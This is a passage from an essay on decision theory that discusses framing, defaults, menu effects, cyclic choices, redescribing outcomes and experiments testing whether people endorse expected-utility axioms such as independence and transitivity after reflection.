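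Context effects have been compared with a visual illusion. Two tabletops are drawn the same size, but one looks longer and thinner because the drawing suggests that its long side stretches away from the viewer. In a real room, a table that looked like this would be longer. One man who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it forty years later sees the two tops as equal, because he has trouble interpreting images in three dimensions. He judges the drawing correctly, but the same trouble makes it harder for him to find a real coffee table.

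A description's wording can be a clue because speakers do not choose words at random. People are more likely to call a four-ounce container with two ounces of liquid "half empty" if it used to be full. They are also more likely to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if it saves more patients than the old one. A patient who hears only that 90% of patients survive therefore has some reason to think the treatment compares well with the alternatives.

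In a 2017 study, Lim Leong, McKenzie and others described a basketball player's record to some participants as shots made and to others as shots missed. Those who read about shots made thought the average player scored less often than the other group did, so this player looked better by comparison. These inferences were enough to produce the framing effect, which weakened when the researchers blocked the inferences.

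Defaults can work as recommendations. In a 2006 study, McKenzie and two co-authors asked people to imagine setting their state's policy on organ donation. Participants who were willing to donate, or thought others should, were much more likely to make donation the default. Other participants, who read that policymakers had chosen this default, tended to infer that the policymakers favoured donation and were donors themselves. A third of the undergraduates in this research were unsure whether they were willing to donate. Someone who is unsure can reasonably give weight to a recommendation. But this defence does not cover people who keep a default because they never read the form.

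### What people learn from the menu

An experiment that Sher and McKenzie published in 2014 tests dynamic coherence directly. Participants set salaries for applicants to a programming job that required YT, a fictitious programming language. Both applicants had the same degree from the same university, but they differed in other ways:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade point average | 3.8 | 3.1 |
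| Programs written in YT | 10 | 70 |

Participants who saw only one candidate offered more to A than to B, but those who saw both offered more to B. Psychologists usually regard this as a preference reversal that violates procedure invariance.

The researchers also asked participants to estimate the low, average and high numbers of YT programs among all the applicants. The estimates shifted towards the numbers for the candidates each participant had seen. Someone who sees only A may think that ten programs is normal, and someone who sees only B may think that seventy is. Neither candidate's experience stands out, so the candidates' grades matter more. Someone who sees both candidates has reason to think that ten is low and seventy is high.

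To test whether these beliefs could produce the reversal, the researchers paired, or "yoked", each member of a new group with an earlier participant. The new participant received the earlier one's estimates as background information and then evaluated a single candidate. People offered A more when their estimates came from someone who had seen one candidate, and B more when they came from someone who had seen both. Giving people these beliefs reproduced the reversal, even though nobody in the new group saw two candidates.

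Christopher Hsee, who designed the original version of the experiment, explained the reversal by "evaluability": people give little weight to an attribute that is hard to assess in isolation. Cass Sunstein explains such reversals the same way in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A*, and doubts that people necessarily judge better when they see the options together. Hsee agrees with Sher and McKenzie that participants who see only one candidate cannot tell how good ten programs is. They disagree about whether seeing both candidates makes people weigh experience differently or only tells them more about it. The yoked participants' answers favour the second view, at least for this problem. The same explanation fits the voters who could not tell whether 1,000 new jobs was a lot.

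Information may also explain the attraction and compromise effects. In 1995, Birger Wernerfelt proposed a model in which shoppers know how their tastes compare with other people's but do not know what is on the market. Suppose a shopper with average tastes sees a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, and is unsure which suits her. When the shop adds an expensive camera, she infers that the mid-priced one is near the middle of the market, so she buys it.

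Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer tested this idea in 1997. Participants first compared their own tastes with those of other consumers. They then saw two or three products of each kind and estimated the quality of each relative to everything on the market. From these answers, the researchers calculated how much the third product should affect a rational shopper's choice. Participants made their actual choices a week later. Inference largely accounted for both menu effects, but both were somewhat larger than the researchers had calculated.

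The excess is not necessarily irrational. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) show that menu effects can arise in people who maximise expected value but can calculate it only imprecisely. For them, comparisons with a third option can be useful evidence. A shopper may be unsure how to trade weight against battery life, but she can easily see that one heavy laptop's battery lasts longer than another's. The excess could also come from errors in measuring what participants believed, or from a bias that has nothing to do with information.

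### Cyclic choices from transitive preferences

A person with transitive preferences can still make choices that form a cycle. *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences* (Kirchsteiger and Puppe, 1996) gives the example of a woman who eats in three unfamiliar restaurants. She likes a good steak best, then frog legs, then salmon, and a bad steak least.

- The first restaurant is modest and offers salmon or steak. She suspects that the steak is bad and orders salmon.
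- The second offers salmon or frog legs, and she orders frog legs.
- The third offers frog legs or steak. She takes the frog legs as a sign of a good kitchen and orders steak.

An observer who records only the names of the dishes will conclude that she prefers salmon to steak, steak to frog legs, and frog legs to salmon. This apparent cycle arises because her belief about the steak changed while her ranking stayed the same.

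Even tiny differences in belief can produce a cycle. Kirchsteiger and Puppe consider any rule that always chooses exactly one of two options and never rejects an option that the person is certain is better. They prove that, however small the permitted difference between the beliefs that the three menus produce, some beliefs within that limit lead to a cycle. This is possible because a slight hint can change the choice of someone who is almost undecided. An experimenter who finds a cycle must therefore rule out even weak clues in the menus before concluding that the person's preferences are intransitive.

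Johannes Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie used this idea in 2015 to predict when people would choose in cycles. They invented three sound systems with three meaningless attributes, so that participants could judge a value only by comparing it with others:

| | Harmonic Range (mill) | Sound Depth (sones) | Acoustic Power (phons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 17 | 3.4 |
| System B | 26 | 12 | 2.0 |
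| System C | 16 | 29 | 1.4 |

Participants saw two systems at a time. If they cared equally about all three attributes, they had reason to choose the system that was better on two of them. A beat B on depth and power, B beat C on range and power, and C beat A on range and depth.

These choices form a cycle, but a transitive ranking can lie behind each of them. As a simple illustration, suppose that a participant gives the worse of the two visible values 0 and the better one 1 on each attribute, then adds up the scores. The third system's place on the same scale shows how she would rate it if she saw it without changing her beliefs about what is normal:

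| Systems she sees | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.35 | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| B and C | 3.03 | 2.00 | 1.00 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| A and C | 1.00 | 2.55 | 2.00 | B ≻ C ≻ A |

In the first row, for example, C's depth of 29 looks extraordinary to someone who has seen only 12 and 17. Müller-Trede and his colleagues derived the same three rankings by analyzing what a reasonable person would infer. Transitivity applies to a ranking at a given state of belief, and each of these rankings satisfies it.

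People often choose differently when they face the same pair twice, so a single cycle proves little. The researchers therefore asked for repeated choices and used a condition called the triangle inequality. If P(A, B) is the probability that a participant chooses A over B, then:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

The inequality holds for anyone whose ranking is always transitive and does not depend on which pair she sees, even if the ranking varies at random from one occasion to the next. Someone who always chose as in the table would score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that no experiment had clearly shown a violation. In the sound-system experiment, a third of participants showed statistically significant violations. More than half did so in a second task, in which some attribute values were missing.

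This defence of cyclic choices depends on participants forgetting what they have seen. By the second pair, a participant has seen all three systems, so if she remembered their values, she could form one ranking and keep to it. Her cycles may be the best she can do with limited memory, but they would be hard to excuse if she remembered everything.

### Context as part of the outcome

In other cases, people learn nothing from the context but still have reason to care about it. The economist Amartya Sen imagines a dinner guest who would like an apple from a basket. If the basket holds only one, she takes nothing, because she does not want to take the last apple. If it holds two, she takes one. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates menu independence.

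In another of Sen's examples, the options do give the chooser information. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the acquaintance. Sen concludes that an observer cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to achieve.

A theorist can reconcile the guest's choices with the axioms by describing her options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" are different outcomes, and she ranks the second above nothing and the first below it. The same method can remove a cycle, as in an example from John Broome about a man called Maurice:

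1. Offered a trip to Rome or a holiday at home, Maurice stays at home because sightseeing bores him.
2. Offered Rome or a mountaineering trip, he chooses Rome because mountains frighten him.
3. Offered mountaineering or home, he chooses mountaineering because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home.

With three options, his preferences form a cycle:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Now divide "home" into two outcomes: staying at home after turning down Rome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains. The cycle becomes an ordinary ranking:

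home (not Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (not the mountains)

Broome uses this approach to defend transitivity in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a buyer who notices speed when she compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C. Some philosophers think her preferences could reasonably form a cycle. Broome would reply that if the comparison changes how she perceives a car, the description of the car should include this. If it does not, her view of the car should stay the same. He would conclude that her preferences should be transitive in both cases.

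### The charge of emptiness

If theorists may relabel options whenever they like, no choice can violate transitivity. Suppose that every description includes the rejected alternative. Maurice's three choices then involve six different options:

- home (not Rome) ≻ Rome (not home)
- Rome (not the mountains) ≻ mountaineering (not Rome)
- mountaineering (not home) ≻ home (not the mountains)

A cycle needs at least one option to appear in two comparisons, and here none does. The same would be true of anyone's choices, however foolish. An axiom that no choices can violate gives no guidance, and the claim that any behaviour, including an AI system's, maximises some utility function raises a similar worry. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, draws the related conclusion that rankings that exist only at the moment of choice are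 consistent with rational choice theory, but that if people have no others, the theory is "almost a tautology and largely useless".

Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it were irrational for Maurice to care which trip he had turned down, he would have to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and the cycle would return:

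home (not Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (not the mountains) ∼ home (not Rome)

Maurice is therefore consistent only if a rational person can care about not being a coward. That seems plausible, and so does the idea that a guest can rationally want to be polite. It is much less plausible that a patient could rationally prefer surgery described by its survival rates to the same surgery described by its death rates.

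This solution conflicts with a view that many philosophers take from David Hume, that rationality requires preferences to be consistent with one another but does not rule out any single preference. Broome's rule requires judgements about which preferences are rational before anyone can apply the axioms. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a moderate version of Hume's view. It argues that decision theory presupposes a description of the problem that includes everything relevant to the agent, and so cannot be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. On this view, Maurice may distinguish the two outcomes if he cares about the difference, whether or not he should.

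That answer is reasonable, but it leaves open how anyone else could know what Maurice cares about. Kirchsteiger and Puppe point out that an observer usually has to list the options before the person chooses. If she revises the list afterwards because the choices look intransitive, she is no longer testing transitivity. They quote Paul Anand's remark that transitivity would then be "a matter of language, not of behaviour". Anand also showed that transitive behaviour can always be redescribed as intransitive.

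An acceptable redescription therefore needs support from something other than the choices it is meant to make consistent. For example, the guest might say that she dislikes taking the last of anything, and she might also leave the last slice of cake. Choices alone may not show whether a redescription is acceptable, because some of the comparisons it introduces can never be offered as choices. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains, since each outcome depends on a different offer.

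### Reasons that recur across contexts

In *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016), the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List present a theory that gives redescription more content. In their theory, a person focuses on some properties of the options and chooses the option whose properties she most prefers. Context can affect her choice by changing which properties she focuses on, or because she cares about a property that relates to the context itself, such as whether an option conforms to a social norm.

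Sen's guest cares about a property of the context, and her preferences can stay the same from one dinner to the next. The car buyer focuses on different properties in different comparisons. The theory can explain both people's choices without implying that both are rational, and the car buyer's are harder to justify. If she cares about safety, it does not become less important when she is looking at a beautiful car. If she would choose differently after considering all three properties together, she has reason to regard her earlier choice as a mistake.

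The theory is also not empty, because it rules out some sets of choices. According to the Paris School of Economics' summary of *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, four theorems give the conditions under which a reason-based explanation exists, and a fifth gives conditions under which its predictions are accurate. The theory can make predictions because the same properties recur in new combinations. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, she should also leave the last pear. If she takes the pear, either politeness was not her reason or she sees some relevant difference between the fruits.

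### Counterfactual outcomes

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) specify the larger set of outcomes in advance, with each outcome including the agent's decision, its result and the results that the alternatives would have had. They show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to lotteries over these outcomes. An agent can therefore care about regret or about causing harm and still satisfy all four axioms. The same agent may appear to violate them if an observer records only what actually happened.

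In a version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each, so these preferences violate independence if only the money counts. But winning nothing may be worse for someone who could have had $3,000. If the outcomes include what the rejected lottery would have paid, the same lottery is no longer mixed into both options, so independence does not apply.

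Koch and colleagues reproduce both choices with a formula from regret theory. Utility is the amount won plus 1 − e^(−λr), where r is that amount minus what the other lottery would have paid, and λ sets the strength of regret. The formula fits the choices when λ is 0.003, but that value implies that winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000 is about as bad as losing $163,000. The redescription makes the choices coherent, but this version is not a believable account of why people make them.

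Another of their examples shows why it matters whether the added detail is relevant. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had objected that counterfactual utility could recommend Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of death over Russian roulette with a 1/7 chance. This happens if a life that only the safer gun would spare counts half as much as a life that only the riskier gun would spare, but nobody has a reason to value lives this way.

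Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge's choice between releasing people before trial and imposing cash bail. Without bail, 5/6 of them would avoid another arrest, and with bail, 6/7 would. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents an arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who gives an arrest that bail prevents half the weight of one it causes will compare 7% with 12% and release them. This weighting is defensible, because many people think it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it.

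The two cases are formally identical, so the four axioms apply to both in the same way. The researchers show that adding a fifth axiom, which makes counterfactual outcomes irrelevant, restores ordinary expected utility. Whether to accept this axiom depends on what matters in the particular case, and the same question arises with Broome's rule.

### Which context effects remain

The two defences cover different effects, and some effects fall outside both:

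| Context effect | Does the context carry information? | Is it part of the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, when people know little else | Often | No |
| Defaults | Often, as a recommendation | Rarely |
| Seeing job candidates alone or together | Yes | No |
| Attraction and compromise effects | Largely, if the products are unfamiliar | Rarely |
| Leaving the last apple | No | Yes |
| Framing of the lung-cancer treatments | Doubtful | No |
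| Reversals between choosing and pricing | No | No |
| Random anchors | No | No |

Reversals between choosing and pricing are the clearest cases of inconsistency. The experimenters stated the prizes and probabilities exactly, so participants could learn nothing about the bets from being asked to price them. Pricing a bet also doesn't change what its owner has. Random anchors are similar, since someone's social security number gives her no reason to value a keyboard more. Such anchors have less influence than the early experiments suggested, however. The noise experiments are less clear because participants may have taken the 10 or 50 cents the experimenter mentioned as a hint about a reasonable price.

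Framing effects depend on what people already know. McKenzie and colleagues note that if someone knows the standard treatment has an 85% survival rate, it should hardly matter whether she hears that a new one saves 80% of patients or loses 20%. If her preference still changes, she fails the test of dynamic coherence. In the lung-cancer experiment, respondents had full figures for both treatments, and each group read about both in the same terms, so the wording did not single out either treatment as better. The wording may have hinted that deaths during surgery deserved attention, but experienced doctors presumably knew this already, and they were as susceptible to the framing as patients were. Hill, who defends constructed preferences in general, agrees that it is irrational to treat two options differently when only their descriptions differ.

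Some menu effects probably belong with these failures. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, draws on experiments in which contrast with a reference point distorts people's judgement of an option. A flat may look shabby to a buyer who has just seen a luxurious one, even if she knows the local market well. The comparison has taught her nothing new about the flat and won't make it any worse to live in. If she turns the flat down because of the comparison, neither defence applies.

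## Do people accept the axioms after thinking about them?

Someone who chooses one bet and then puts a higher price on the other is inconsistent, but she may not see why she should change either answer. Many defenders of the axioms reply that if she understands an axiom, sees that her choices violate it and wants to change them, the violation was a mistake by her own standards. If most people react this way, the axioms are good norms for most people, however often they break them. This argument gives a reason to follow the axioms that does not rest on a definition of rationality, which is what Małecka found missing.

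In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a test of rationality, which Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) discuss in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Gilboa counts behavior as rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after someone has shown her an analysis of it. Violating an axiom is then a mistake only if she regrets it once she has heard the explanation, so two people can make identical choices and only one of them be irrational. A weakness of the test is that, taken literally, it does not distinguish someone who stands by her choices because she did not follow the explanation from someone who followed it and disagreed.

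### The Allais paradox

The best-known case for the test dates from May 1952, when Allais and Savage both attended the Paris conference on risk. Over lunch, Allais asked Savage to choose between hypothetical gambles in two situations. In the dollar version that Savage later published, the first choice was between:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

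The second choice was between:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, and a chance of winning more doesn't seem worth a 1% risk of missing it. In the other choice, he would probably win nothing with either gamble, so he might as well try for the larger prize.

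These preferences violate independence. Let S be $500,000 for certain, and let R be a lottery that gives $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Each gamble is a mixture that contains S or R with probability 0.11:

- Gamble 1 = 0.11 S + 0.89 ($500,000)
- Gamble 2 = 0.11 R + 0.89 ($500,000)
- Gamble 3 = 0.11 S + 0.89 ($0)
- Gamble 4 = 0.11 R + 0.89 ($0)

By independence, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must prefer S to R, and anyone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must prefer R to S. No utility function fits both preferences because, with u($0) set to 0, preferring Gamble 1 requires 0.11 u($500,000) to be greater than 0.10 u($2,500,000), and preferring Gamble 4 requires it to be smaller.

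Savage changed his mind after he pictured the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the ticket drawn is numbered 12 to 100, his choice makes no difference in either situation. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2. He decided he would rather have the $500,000 on those tickets, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his original answer, but wrote that in reversing it "I have corrected an error".

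Savage violated the axiom and then regretted it, as the argument predicts, but he had built his theory on that axiom, so his reaction is weak evidence about other people. The axiom also did not determine which answer he should correct. He could have restored consistency by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead, so he had to decide by his own taste. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about transitivity. If someone's three choices form a cycle, transitivity requires changing at least one of them but does not determine which.

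### Arguing with people about independence

According to Mongin (2017), Allais had hinted at an "experimental definition of rationality", and a few papers in the 1970s followed this up by asking people for the reasons behind their choices. In the most influential experiment, Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people Allais's problems, showed them arguments for and against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their answers, and violating the axiom remained the most common pattern. Many researchers concluded that the violations expressed real preferences, but the sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical.

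Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 participants, who knew that one of their choices would determine what they earned. The experimenters showed the lotteries as strips of numbered tickets, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery a participant chose. Participants who had violated the axiom read Savage's argument for obeying it, while those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then repeated the two choices.

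Both arguments persuaded some participants. Of the 60 who had violated the axiom, 32 (53%) obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 (36%) switched to the pattern Allais had defended, and two more violated the axiom in the opposite direction. The total number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61. They were split about equally between the two directions at first, but afterwards 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 the opposite one, for which nobody had offered an argument. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a larger follow-up by Humphrey and Kruse (2025) as further evidence that violations of independence persist.

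Humphrey and Kruse conclude that it can be reasonable to violate the axiom. Their data support this for the 17 people, out of 147, who chose Allais's pattern both before and after reading Savage's case against it. But Savage's argument persuaded more than half of those who read it. People seem least willing to defend a violation when they have no rationale for it.

### Letting people choose their own rules

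An argument from an experimenter may sway people because of who presents it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by asking participants which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any violations. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered transitivity, independence, menu independence and three other axioms:

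- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a component, replacing it in both with another shared component does not change your choice. This follows from independence, and people who choose Gambles 1 and 4 violate it.
- Dominance: you choose a lottery that gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more.
- Consistency: if you choose A over B once, you always do.

Participants saw each axiom as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They could select the axiom as a rule or keep the decision for themselves. If the experimenters picked the transitivity decision for payment, a participant who had selected that rule would choose between A and B and between B and C. If she chose A and then B, a computer would choose A over C for her. A participant who had not selected the rule would make the last choice herself.

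People may select rules to please the experimenter or to save effort, so the researchers added six "control axioms" that reversed the conclusions of the real ones. Under the control for transitivity, anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. On average, participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time. Rates for the real axioms ranged from 82% for branch independence to 90% for dominance.

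Participants then made 33 lottery choices, many of them taken from earlier studies because they tended to produce violations. Participants were no more likely to follow an axiom if they had wanted to follow it. They violated the axioms they had selected 30% of the time and the ones they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had selected and the choices she had made. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck's main finding is that 79% of revisions favoured the axiom, compared with 36% for the controls. These are shares of the conflicts that participants resolved in one of two ways, by changing their lottery choices to fit the rule or by dropping the rule. The counts, which Bayle and colleagues give in their reanalysis,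 show how much the denominator matters:

| | Real axioms | Control axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between a selected rule and a choice | 468 | 124 |
| Conflicts resolved in one of the two ways | 277 | 69 |
| Conflicts resolved by changing the lottery choices | 218 | 25 |
| Changed choices as a share of resolved conflicts | 79% | 36% |
| Changed choices as a share of all conflicts | 47% | 20% |

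Participants who selected an axiom and then violated it corrected their choices a little less than half the time. They dropped the axiom in 13% of conflicts and left 37% unresolved, some perhaps because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, in which participants paid $1 to keep a decision for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could resolve a conflict with a given axiom and 65% the last time.

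### Transitivity and menu independence do better than independence

The averages also hide large differences between axioms:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit it | Dropped it | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Menu independence | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
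| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |

Dominance was the most popular axiom. But when participants' choices conflicted with the rule they had selected, those who had selected the absurd opposite of dominance were more likely to change their choices to fit their rule than those who had selected dominance itself. This comparison rests on only 16 conflicts, but it is hard to read as support for dominance.

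Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data axiom by axiom. The original test treated each conflict as a separate observation, so people with many conflicts counted for more. They instead calculated a correction rate for each person. Transitivity and menu independence were then the only axioms for which people corrected their choices significantly more often than for the control. The same may be true of consistency, but too few people selected its control for a useful comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, with 500 participants, gave a similar result for independence. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was independence or its opposite.

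Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on menu independence with 451 people. Those who had selected the axiom and violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control, so most violations of the axiom remained. In total, 78% of participants selected menu independence and 51% selected its opposite. At least 29% therefore selected both, although no one can obey both when they apply to the same choice. Many of these endorsements cannot have come from a firm understanding of the rules.

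Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why independence did poorly. People may reject it, as the experiments on the Allais paradox suggest. Or they may not see that they have violated it, because independence, branch independence and dominance all involve mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. These explanations have opposite implications for the axiom as a norm, and the revision data do not show which is right. In the laboratory, participants dropped independence in only 16% of conflicts. In most of the others, they either corrected their choices or kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it.

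### Violations that people stand by

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom and then violated it. Anyone who thought independence a bad rule and declined it from the start could not appear in the revision figures. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to give such people a voice. In Bonn, 237 participants considered dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a different version of consistency, which requires people to treat two lotteries alike if they give the same prizes with the same probabilities. The researchers made four main changes:

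- They left out the control axioms, which might make the real ones look better by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules.
- They displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what each would pay on the same draw.
- They let everyone reconsider every choice, including choices that broke no axiom, and showed all the choices relevant to an axiom together.
- They classified violations whether or not the participant had selected the axiom at the start.

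One of their problems shows why the display might matter. A single draw determines what both lotteries pay:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and Lottery 2 only 58%. By dominance, people should choose Lottery 1. But if the draw falls in the last column, someone with Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to take Lottery 2.

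Herweg and colleagues studied 237 people and four axioms, which gave 948 cases. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant endorsed the axiom in the end and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she declined the axiom in the end and still violated it. In 59% of cases the participant's choices never violated the axiom, and in 16% her answers fitted neither definition. Of the remaining quarter, 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes.

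They also classified people, but only those who violated none of the four axioms or whose behaviour fell into the same category for every axiom they did violate. Slightly under half qualified, and most of the rest gave mixed or unclear answers. Among those who qualified, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% made only mistakes and 52% made only intentional violations. This last group was about 23% of all 237 participants.

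Of the clear violations, 91% were intentional for branch independence, 75% for consistency, 73% for transitivity and 45% for dominance. Herweg and colleagues did not test the independence axiom itself, but it implies branch independence, so anyone who rejects branch independence cannot coherently accept independence.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which participants the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues followed Nielsen and Rehbeck in excluding participants who had not selected the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. It fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

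Neither way of counting is neutral. Excluding people who decline an axiom removes its firmest critics, but some of the people who decline it may not be critics at all. In about seven in ten of the intentional violations, the participant had not selected the axiom at the start and never changed her mind. Some of these people surely rejected it, but someone who was puzzled or tired would look the same in the data. Nielsen and Rehbeck also point out that a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to select it, since she loses nothing by choosing for herself.

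The control axioms may account for some of the difference in endorsement. Without them, 83% of participants selected dominance and 68% selected transitivity, not far below the Ohio figures of 90% and 83%. But only 40% selected branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues also worded and drew the axioms differently, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the controls. Removing the controls also left no way to tell how many participants would have selected any rule they were shown.

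The display strongly affected how people chose but had little effect on whether they stood by their choices. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each lottery's prizes in order without showing which ones coincide. Nobody in this group violated dominance, whereas 52% of the main group had done so at least once. Violations of transitivity and branch independence were more common than in the main group. For the three axioms that people still violated, 71% to 87% of clear violations were intentional, similar to the main group.

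The experiments also differed in what participants judged. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants assessed a general rule about unknown lotteries, with no hint of why anyone might want to break it. Humphrey and Kruse's participants read an argument about two particular choices. People can easily approve of a general principle and still make an exception when they find one attractive, just as people who believe in keeping promises sometimes think it right to break one.

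### Reconsidering retirement investments

If people don't accept independence because it is difficult, they should accept it more readily when it is split into simpler parts. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) divided it into six principles, each requiring people to make the same choice in two slightly different presentations. In one pair, participants chose between investments whose returns depended on two successive chances, and then between the same investments with the two probabilities multiplied together. The participants were 596 Cornell students making hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them returned for another session two to four weeks later.

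The researchers showed participants pairs of their own answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both situations or to choose differently. They included many pairs that were already consistent, to check whether people would change their answers simply because someone had asked. Participants who attended both sessions changed inconsistent answers to consistent ones 46% of the time, but changed consistent answers only 2% of the time. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies fell from 22% of the possible number to 8%, and intransitive rankings from 38% to 5%.

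People accepted most of independence once they could see what it required, which favours the explanation from difficulty. They resisted one of the six principles, that an earlier decision to turn down a safe investment should not affect later choices between risky ones. Its violation rate was 14% at both the start and the end. Allais and Savage disagree about a similar principle, since Gamble 2's losing ticket seems worse because the player could have had $500,000 for certain. But participants who violated the principle became more cautious about as often as they became bolder, so the simple version of this idea that the researchers tested does not explain their choices.

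The experiment also provides some evidence about completeness, which the other experiments could not test because they required a choice every time. When participants' choices formed a cycle, the researchers asked them to rank the options but let them refuse. They refused in 160 of 591 cases. They said they did not know which option they preferred in 46% of the refusals, and that the options were equally good in only 15%. Some may have refused just because they were tired, but these answers are what we would expect if people's preferences remained incomplete after reflection. None of the experiments tested continuity.

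### Is the endorsement itself constructed?

In the argument from reflection, a person's view of an axiom has more authority than her choices between lotteries. But she may never have thought about the axiom before the experiment, so she may construct her view of it the way she constructs a price for a bet. Several findings suggest that people do this. Support for branch independence was twice as high in one experiment as in another. Half the participants in the replication selected a rule that contradicts menu independence, and arguments on either side of the Allais paradox changed some people's minds.

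Even Savage's change of mind may have depended on presentation. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes an experiment in which the paradox disappeared when the display split the outcomes into separate parts. Savage's table also divides the certain $500,000 of Gamble 1 into three columns, which makes the comparison with Gamble 2 easier and the certainty less striking. Humphrey and Kruse's strips of tickets separated the outcomes too, and their participants showed no systematic Allais pattern until they had read the arguments.

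A defender of Savage can reply that the table is a better description because it shows that 89 of the 100 tickets make no difference to the choice, which is hard to see from the percentages. This is a good reply to someone who overlooked that fact. But the percentages make it easier to see that only Gamble 1 guarantees a prize. A person who reflects well should consider both facts, and people who have done so may still disagree about whether certainty is worth accepting lower expected winnings.

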